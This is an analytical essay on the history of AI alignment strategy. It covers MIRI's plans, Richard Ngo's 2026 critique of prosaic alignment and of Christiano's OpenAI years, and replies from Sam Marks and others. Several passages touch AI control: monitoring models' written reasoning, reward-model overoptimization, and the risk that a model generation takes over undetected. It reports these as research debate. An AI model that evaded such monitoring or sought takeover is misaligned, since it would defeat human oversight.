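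This is fairly good evidence about what people believed, because the curves from 2017 still exist. It doesn't show whether anyone with such views controlled a large amount of money, which was Yudkowsky's main question. He had said in advance that he wouldn't be impressed by dissenters who were merely allowed to talk.

His complaint also doesn't fit the grants of 2016 and 2017 well. Cotra's estimate came out three years after the 2017 grant. A funder who expects AI to take a long time should also be *more* willing to pay for basic theory, because there is time for it to produce results. In 2016 the advisers were skeptical of MIRI partly because they took short timelines seriously and worried that its work would be useless if deep learning succeeded within 20 years.

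Yudkowsky's complaint doesn't explain why MIRI did so little work on machine learning, because MIRI had more money than it could spend in 2017 and said in 2020 that its funding situation was good. The complaint may well be right about later years, or about how urgently funders treated the whole problem.

### Did MIRI still plan to build advanced AI itself?

In a 2026 discussion with Ngo, Wei Dai argued that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, it would have been funding a small team's attempt to build its own self-improving AI. Ngo asked for a source showing that MIRI still planned this in 2016.

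Dai had three pieces of evidence: MIRI had stated such a plan around 2013, Dai couldn't remember or find any clear retraction until much later, and some time after 2016 Taylor had told Dai that MIRI was trying to recruit people for a serious push towards human-level AI. Dai added that by then MIRI's goal had been moving away from an AI that would work out what humanity really wants, towards one that would perform a single important task, such as preventing anyone else from building a dangerous system.

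Ngo suspected that Dai was overstating how well this described MIRI's strategy. He also thought it mattered less than Dai supposed, because the first step of the plan was to solve agent foundations. MIRI would reach the dangerous part only if it succeeded at that step, and by then everyone would understand the situation much better. Dai doubted that success would make the rest of the plan safe.

MIRI's public documents don't settle whether it planned to build AI itself. The 2016 programme was explicitly about AI that performs limited tasks, and in her talk Taylor hoped that such an AI could prevent global catastrophes and give people time to build something more ambitious. That matches the goal Dai describes. But Taylor said only that she wanted to know how to train such a system, not that MIRI would train it. The secret research that began in 2017 is consistent with a plan to build AI, and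 also with MIRI's stated wish not to help other people build it sooner.

A group that expects to build the first advanced AI itself can choose a design it knows how to align, so it has little reason to study other people's neural networks. Christiano started from the opposite assumption, that alignment researchers were too few to build better AI than everyone else. If Dai is right that MIRI planned to build its own, much of its apparent doctrine about deep learning may have followed from that plan, which it had good reason not to advertise. The only evidence that MIRI had this plan in 2016 is an old document and Dai's memory of what Taylor said.

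### A memory that somebody checked

Many accounts of these years rely on memories of old conversations, and in one case somebody checked. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that around 2017 Yudkowsky had said on Facebook that he expected symbolic AI rather than deep learning to lead to human-level AI. The commenter complained that Yudkowsky had clearly changed his mind since then and never explained why.

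Another user said this was made up and quoted a 2008 essay in which Yudkowsky wrote that traditional symbolic AI wouldn't produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon. The original commenter stood by the story, now dating the exchange to 2015 or 2016, and suggested that Yudkowsky might have changed his mind about symbolic AI by then.

In January 2026 the commenter found the old Facebook threads, which didn't match the original claim. The commenter crossed out the claim, said that important details in it were wrong, and told readers to treat the recollection as unreliable.

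The correction doesn't show that Yudkowsky expected deep learning to succeed. A colleague at MIRI describes him as fairly agnostic all along about which methods would work. Gwern Branwen says that Yudkowsky, like nearly everyone on LessWrong who looked at neural networks in 2008, thought they were much further from success than they were. The commenter's version, in which a leader backed the wrong method and then quietly switched, was a more appealing story, and the commenter defended it with complete confidence until the threads turned up.

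## Richard Ngo's 2026 account and the replies to it

In a series of posts from 2026, Richard Ngo focuses more on whether the turn to current methods did any good than on why it was slow. He argues that it helped three companies race towards AGI in the name of safety and produced little understanding of how to align AGI. Someone who agrees with him may not regret the delay.

Ngo has moved in the opposite direction to the field. For his first five years in AI safety, he was fairly dismissive of agent foundations, but he now works on it. He started as a research engineer at DeepMind, left in 2020 to do conceptual research at Cambridge, and joined OpenAI in 2021, where he worked on governance. He admits that prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. Filan (2022), in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, introduced him as the designer of the AGI Safety Fundamentals course.

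### Two sets of concepts

Ngo (2026), in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, wrote that alignment researchers and machine-learning researchers found it hard to talk to each other because they had different ontologies, or sets of basic concepts for describing a subject. In classic reinforcement learning, for example, a system's goal is its reward function, a rule that turns what happens into a number. Suggesting just telling an AI what to do in English was a kind of category mistake, because an instruction isn't a reward function. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and whether people are testing it, didn't fit this framework either.

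Ngo thinks language models have since shown that the alignment researchers' concepts were better. But before that evidence existed, explaining them was slow and unrewarding. Machine-learning researchers raised objections that seemed nitpicky, partly because the two groups used different concepts and partly, he suspects, because agreeing would have had big implications for their careers and identities.

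This is the closest Ngo comes to explaining the slow turn. It resembles the doctrine explanation, except that here machine-learning researchers hold the doctrine. It might also help explain why few people could train neural networks, though he doesn't draw that conclusion. In *What just happened?* he adds that even after deep learning's early successes, people took longer to believe it would scale up easily, which fits the explanation that they were honestly uncertain.

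A reply from a former DeepMind employee gave more direct evidence. The employee, who joined the company's communications and policy staff in 2018, recalled coaching researchers to dismiss questions about existential risk as science-fiction alarmism. The safety team could publish more without disapproval only after months of internal lobbying. The resistance came from middle managers rather than senior leadership. This account supports the institutional explanation, at least for what DeepMind's researchers could say in public.

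Ngo regrets how alignment researchers tried to win over machine-learning researchers. He thinks they wasted time translating their ideas and sometimes confused themselves. His main example is the term "goal misgeneralization". Suppose a game character is trained to collect a coin that is always at the right-hand end of the level. When somebody moves the coin, the character ignores it and runs right. The term implies that the system generalized incorrectly, but "get the coin" and "go right" fitted the training equally well. He argues that nobody has defined what correct generalization would be, and that the new name obscures this.

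Ngo now thinks much less of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, the 2022 paper he wrote with Chan and Mindermann, because its main goal was more or less to translate alignment ideas. Reviewers liked the paper, but the chair rejected it as "too speculative". He says that Open Philanthropy and others, including himself, pushed hard for engagement with machine learning, and calls this a significant mistake. Amodei, Steinhardt and Karnofsky had urged MIRI to move in roughly that direction in 2013.

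Ngo acknowledges that machine-learning researchers are good at making alignment researchers more precise. The replies to *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* suggest why this precision matters. Ngo had praised researchers who describe a language model in terms of the characters, or personas, it can play. One commenter called this work a collection of unfalsifiable stories and thought that typical safety work at AI companies did more good. Ngo advised protecting new ideas from machine-learning standards until they are strong enough to replace the old ones, but he doesn't say how to identify the bad ideas in the meantime.

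### A forecast and a strategy

Ngo begins *What just happened?* by saying that developers are now much closer to AGI without having learned anything fundamentally new about intelligence, much as Christiano thought possible in 2016. He also thinks Christiano was right to expect slower progress from human-level AI to superintelligence than Yudkowsky did.

But he told one reader that the idea of prosaic AI combined a forecast with a research plan, and that the two are less closely linked than they seem. Someone could correctly predict that people will build powerful AI by scaling up known methods and still have no good plan for aligning it. This is why Ngo calls the change of approach only a partial paradigm shift. Researchers accepted the forecast, but Christiano "didn't manage to carve out a defensible research strategy".

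Ngo traces the trouble to the two groups Christiano was arguing against in 2016. One group wanted to wait until they knew what powerful AI looked like, and Amodei and Irving later gave similar reasons for building larger language models. The other was MIRI, which Ngo understands to have used its pessimism about prosaic AI to justify trying to build AGI itself, although there is little evidence that MIRI still planned to in 2016. On this reading, Christiano was looking for a way to do alignment research without building AGI, and Ngo admires the attempt.

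### A deep theory for ordinary networks

Ngo thinks Christiano's first mistake was to treat prosaic alignment as the alternative to understanding intelligence. Both Christiano and MIRI seem to have assumed that a deep theory of intelligence would mainly be useful for building a different, safer kind of AI from scratch. But developers might build a neural network without understanding intelligence, and alignment researchers might then use such a theory to align it. Ngo hopes agent foundations can provide that theory.

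He suspects Christiano pictured building an AI and aligning it as two successive steps. In practice, developers apply alignment techniques throughout training, so the training process of an ordinary network could include some very unusual theory.

The name "prosaic AI alignment" added to the confusion. Christiano meant research on aligning prosaic AI, but the name can just as easily mean alignment research of a prosaic kind, and someone who reads it that way will think a theorist can't be doing it. Rob Bensinger may have read it that way when he said that MIRI's 2016 machine-learning programme wasn't prosaic alignment, although it was by Christiano's definition.

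That programme is also a problem for Ngo's history, because MIRI had already tried something very similar to using deep theory to align ordinary networks, a possibility he writes about as if everyone had overlooked it. Christiano's framing had nothing to do with the programme's failure. Christiano didn't rule out the approach in practice either, since his Alignment Research Center now looks for rigorous explanations of what neural networks do. Ngo counts this as a separate line of research and hasn't looked into it deeply.

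Two commenters questioned whether agent foundations can help with neural networks. One argued that intelligence is probably too complicated for anything like a theory of physics, and that studying human intelligence seemed more relevant. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or about life before Darwin, and that a subject always looks messy until somebody finds the theory. This is a good reason to keep looking for a theory, but it applies equally to subjects that really are messy. The other commenter had worked on agent foundations very early, and one paper in the field credits him with the paper's main result. He doubted that the field had much connection to the AI now in development, and called it "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy.

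### Joining OpenAI

Ngo thinks Christiano's second mistake was joining OpenAI and working on the same projects as people who had very different reasons for pursuing them. Christiano was thoughtful about alignment and had been right about prosaic AI, so people took his presence as a sign that OpenAI's overall strategy was sound. Ngo could find no public criticism of OpenAI from Christiano's years there, only an endorsement of its safety team.

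In his book *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby lists Christiano, Amodei and Irving as people who favored aggressive scaling. Christiano has told Ngo that he didn't support scaling up GPT-2. If he had said so at the time, Mallaby would probably not have made the mistake.

Ngo says that he and most alignment researchers at OpenAI did no better, and that he singles out Christiano because Christiano was the most influential. While writing the post, Ngo found that he had once strongly downvoted an essay criticizing the field's silence about AI companies. He thinks he did so because he feared alienating OpenAI.

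Ngo doesn't show that a public objection from Christiano would have changed what OpenAI did, and an employee who attacks the company in public may lose the chance to influence it in private. But Ngo's point is about trust, and outsiders can't judge a company by the people who work there if those people never say what they object to.

The issue came up again when Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. This time he publicly criticized the industry, including OpenAI, as Ngo had found he failed to do before. Ngo still resigned from Constellation over the appointment. Constellation is a research community that is home to several AI safety organizations.

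### Work that leads to other work

In a comment under the post, Ngo suggested sorting research by how directly it deals with the hard parts of alignment. He called the history he built on this "very stylized":

- **Type 1** tries to solve the hard parts. Ngo puts MIRI's research here, and also Christiano's theoretical work on iterated amplification before he joined OpenAI.
- **Type 2** tries to bring about more type 1 research. Ngo's example is Christiano's work at OpenAI, where he developed RLHF as a step towards more ambitious methods.
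- **Type 3** tries to bring about more type 2 research. Amodei scaled up language models partly so that people could give them more meaningful feedback.

Ngo complains that people forgot which work was supposed to lead to which. In his account, Christiano had refuted some of MIRI's views, so RLHF came to look like a central example of alignment research. Hardly anybody publicly questioned Amodei's reasons for scaling, so he came to look like a central example of someone who cared about alignment, and that reputation helped him build Anthropic.

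Suppose there is a 30% chance that RLHF leads to a method that solves one of the hard problems, and a 30% chance that larger models are what RLHF needs. Scaling then has only a 9% chance of helping to solve that problem, but it makes AI more capable either way. Ngo gives no numbers, but this is roughly why he distrusts long chains of justification.

Ngo thinks most of the promised research was never done. By 2018 there were three main proposals for scalable oversight: Christiano's amplification, Irving's debate, and Jan Leike's recursive reward modeling, in which AI systems trained on human feedback help people judge the next ones. Ngo knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research of this kind, and neither got very far. Christiano's explanation, that the models were too small for a long time, could account for some of this, but it doesn't explain why there were so few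 attempts once the models had improved.

WebGPT, a version of GPT that could browse the internet, is one of Ngo's better examples. He remembers John Schulman presenting it in 2021 as an alignment project, because a model that can look things up might be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment worked on it. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which a member of the team described to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". A researcher who was on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team replied that he had said at the time that the honesty argument was obviously weak.

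### Marks on simple methods and uncounted benefits

The most detailed reply came from Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team. Marks accepted part of the criticism. He said that he would have made the same choices as Christiano and should change course if those choices had made things worse, but he wasn't convinced that they had.

He first defended RLHF as a baseline. Suppose, to use invented figures, that researchers train a model by debate, with people judging the arguments, and it answers 85% of hard questions correctly. They then train the same model with plain RLHF, using the same amount of human judgement, and it gets 84%. Without the RLHF result, they wouldn't know that almost all the benefit came from the human labels and hardly any from the debate. Marks thought that skipping such steps almost always backfires.

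Ngo answered that asking "does this work?" yields very little information. He wants researchers to study debate the way Darwin studied beetles, out of curiosity about what is going on. But a curious researcher would also need the comparison, so Marks has the stronger argument here. That argument doesn't settle whether alignment researchers should have gone on to turn the baseline into a product.

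Marks also thought Ngo had ignored how things could be worse. Today's models could cause a lot of havoc but mostly don't. They write out something like their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor. They are also useful for tasks where nobody can check the answer automatically, such as investigating why another model misbehaved. Marks thought all this was largely the result of building AI out of language models. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but he thought most of it was luck and warned against treating it as proof of a good strategy.

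Neither of them tried to measure how much was luck. Developers might have arrived at language models anyway, in which case alignment researchers deserve little credit for the benefits but also less blame for speeding things up. Ngo therefore can't easily attribute the benefits to luck while treating the acceleration as a choice.

They also disagreed about the future. Marks wants each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. For this to work, no generation can take over, and each has to be honest and capable enough to help with its successor. If every step had a 95% chance of success, the chance of ten successes in a row would be about 60%. Ngo objected that nobody can tell how close a model is to taking over, so the plan will appear to be working until it fails.

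Marks compared himself to a weapons engineer who works on targeting to spare civilians but knows that this work also makes the army more effective. Ngo extended the analogy by imagining people in 1905 who foresee a terrible war and work on making weapons more precise. Their success attracts enormous investment in arms, and soon most people who want to prevent the war are working on targeting. Ngo thought such a movement would be dead, because nobody could tell who was sincere, who was rationalizing and who was lying.

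### Rationalization or disagreement?

Ngo attributes much of what happened to motivated reasoning. He thinks people wanted to do something that felt important, often at a prestigious company, and accepted whatever arguments justified it.

One commenter agreed that alignment researchers had sped up AI but thought ordinary disagreement explained more of why they had. Some people expect AI systems to do most of the alignment research, perhaps 90% of it. If they are right, making AI more capable is much less harmful, because the systems will later help solve alignment. Others care more about how good the future is if humanity survives than about raising the chance of survival, and may accept more risk. People with such different assumptions will choose different careers even if they all reason honestly.

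In the argument about overhangs, it is easy to mistake disagreement for bad faith. Ngo had dismissed the claim that faster progress now would mean slower progress later. A commenter replied that the claim had always been about progress at a given level of capability. If AI has to pass through a dangerous stage, and gets there early, when the world has fewer chips, the stage might last, say, twelve months instead of six. That would give people longer to study dangerous systems and respond to them, even if the whole process finished sooner. Another commenter thought events had weakened the argument anyway, because the steepest growth in hardware may well coincide with AI that can improve itself.

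The two explanations can be tested against what people did. If prestige was the main motive, it is strange that Christiano left OpenAI for a small theoretical organisation, where Jacob Hilton, who had worked on WebGPT, later joined him. Ngo replied that the benefits of working at a famous company shrink after a few years, so he would expect some people to leave. This answer is weak because it explains both staying and leaving by the same motive.

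Ngo has a stronger case where somebody's arguments changed with their interests. He remembers Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, arguing that faster progress on algorithms would be safer because it would use up spare computing power. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums to build more chip factories, which would create more spare computing power. But Altman wasn't an alignment researcher, and his conduct is little evidence of whether Christiano was sincere.

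Jan Kulveit, who works with a Prague research group on the alignment of complex systems, raised a different difficulty. In early 2023 his group discussed several ways to get more out of language models, such as giving them space to write down their thoughts. It did not publish these ideas, to avoid speeding up AI, and continued its theoretical work. The group got no credit for this and struggled for a while to keep staff and find money. Such incentives would push people towards practical work at companies even if no one deceived themselves. By 2023 they had the opposite effect to the obstacles that may have slowed the turn to deep learning before 2017.

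### Harm compared with what?

Ngo says he can't reliably judge whether speeding up AI was bad for the world, and that people in the field shouldn't trust themselves to make such judgements. He is confident only that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals, a tendency he calls pessimization, can't be trusted with great power. In this case, the stated goal was to advance alignment faster than capabilities.

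Several readers pointed out that he can't support this conclusion without the comparison he refuses to make. Whether the approach did enough harm to discredit it depends on how much harm it did. Many of the people he criticizes never denied that speeding up AI was a harm, but they thought other benefits outweighed it. To show that they were wrong by their own standards, he would have to weigh that harm against those benefits.

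The word "pessimization" has the same problem. One commenter took it to mean leaving things worse than if you had done nothing, and thought the field had probably improved alignment at any given level of capability. The commenter thought Ngo was comparing what happened with a world in which everybody had worked only on safety. By that standard, you could accuse effective altruists of harming animals because some of them work on other causes. A defender of Ngo replied that the field could still have done better by obvious means, such as staying out of capabilities work. That may be true, but it is a much milder accusation than having made things worse.

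Making AI more capable may also just be easier than aligning it. A group that tried equally hard at both would then advance capabilities more, even without deceiving itself, and anyone who warned the public about AGI would inspire some people to build it.

Ngo answered that his main complaint was the amount of rationalization, and the harm was secondary. He proposed that the community treat appeals to unknowable alternatives as rationalization unless the person making them had shown a lot of integrity, for example by criticizing an employer. His critic preferred a world where people honestly tried to work out the consequences of their actions, even if they sometimes fooled themselves.

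His best argument for the rule is that people underestimate their own influence. Donors had pledged $1 billion to OpenAI, so Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant looked like a 3% contribution. But according to a news report that Ngo cites, OpenAI received only about $133 million in donations, which makes the grant nearly 23% of the total. Better information about the donations would have corrected the estimate, so the example supports checking the figures but gives little reason to stop making such estimates.

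Ngo also needs an estimate of this kind for his own research. If deep insights into intelligence are as powerful as he hopes, they might also help people build stronger AI. When a reader of the first post raised this, Ngo said he had some intuitions about why agent foundations favors alignment, but agreed that he had a deep gap to bridge.

### What Ngo took back

Ngo changed his mind on some points during the discussion. One commenter mentioned that Yudkowsky had liked OpenAI's work on RLHF. Another explained that Yudkowsky had praised a 2020 follow-up, in which a team trained language models to write summaries. The team tested what happens as a model is trained harder to score well on the reward model. People liked the summaries more at first, but past a certain point they liked them less, even though the reward model predicted that they would like them more. Yudkowsky was pleased that the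 team had foreseen this breakdown and measured it.

Ngo called this surprising and useful. He said it moved him somewhat from thinking the work had predictably gone badly towards thinking it was "a reasonable bet at the time" and only looked bad in hindsight. Yudkowsky's praise was for one measurement, so it doesn't show that he approved of the wider plan. But if the field's best-known pessimist admired some of this research when it came out, it is harder to argue that Christiano and his colleagues could only have believed in it by deceiving themselves.

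The other retraction was about Amodei. In 2020 OpenAI published a paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably language models improve with size. For computing power the rule was roughly

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

where L is the model's error at predicting text and C is the computing power used well. Ten times the computing power cuts the error by about 11%. Because the rule held over a very wide range, a company could estimate what a larger model would gain before paying for it.

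Ngo had contrasted MIRI, which kept its research secret for fear of speeding up AI, with Amodei, who Ngo thought wouldn't hold back even this paper. Readers told him that OpenAI had delayed it for about six months, and one had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo explained that he had inferred Amodei's position from his role as team leader and senior author. He withdrew the claim, though he still suspected that the source was being too kind to Amodei. The claim was a small part of the post, but much of Ngo's case rests on similar guesses about what people privately wanted, most of which are harder to check.
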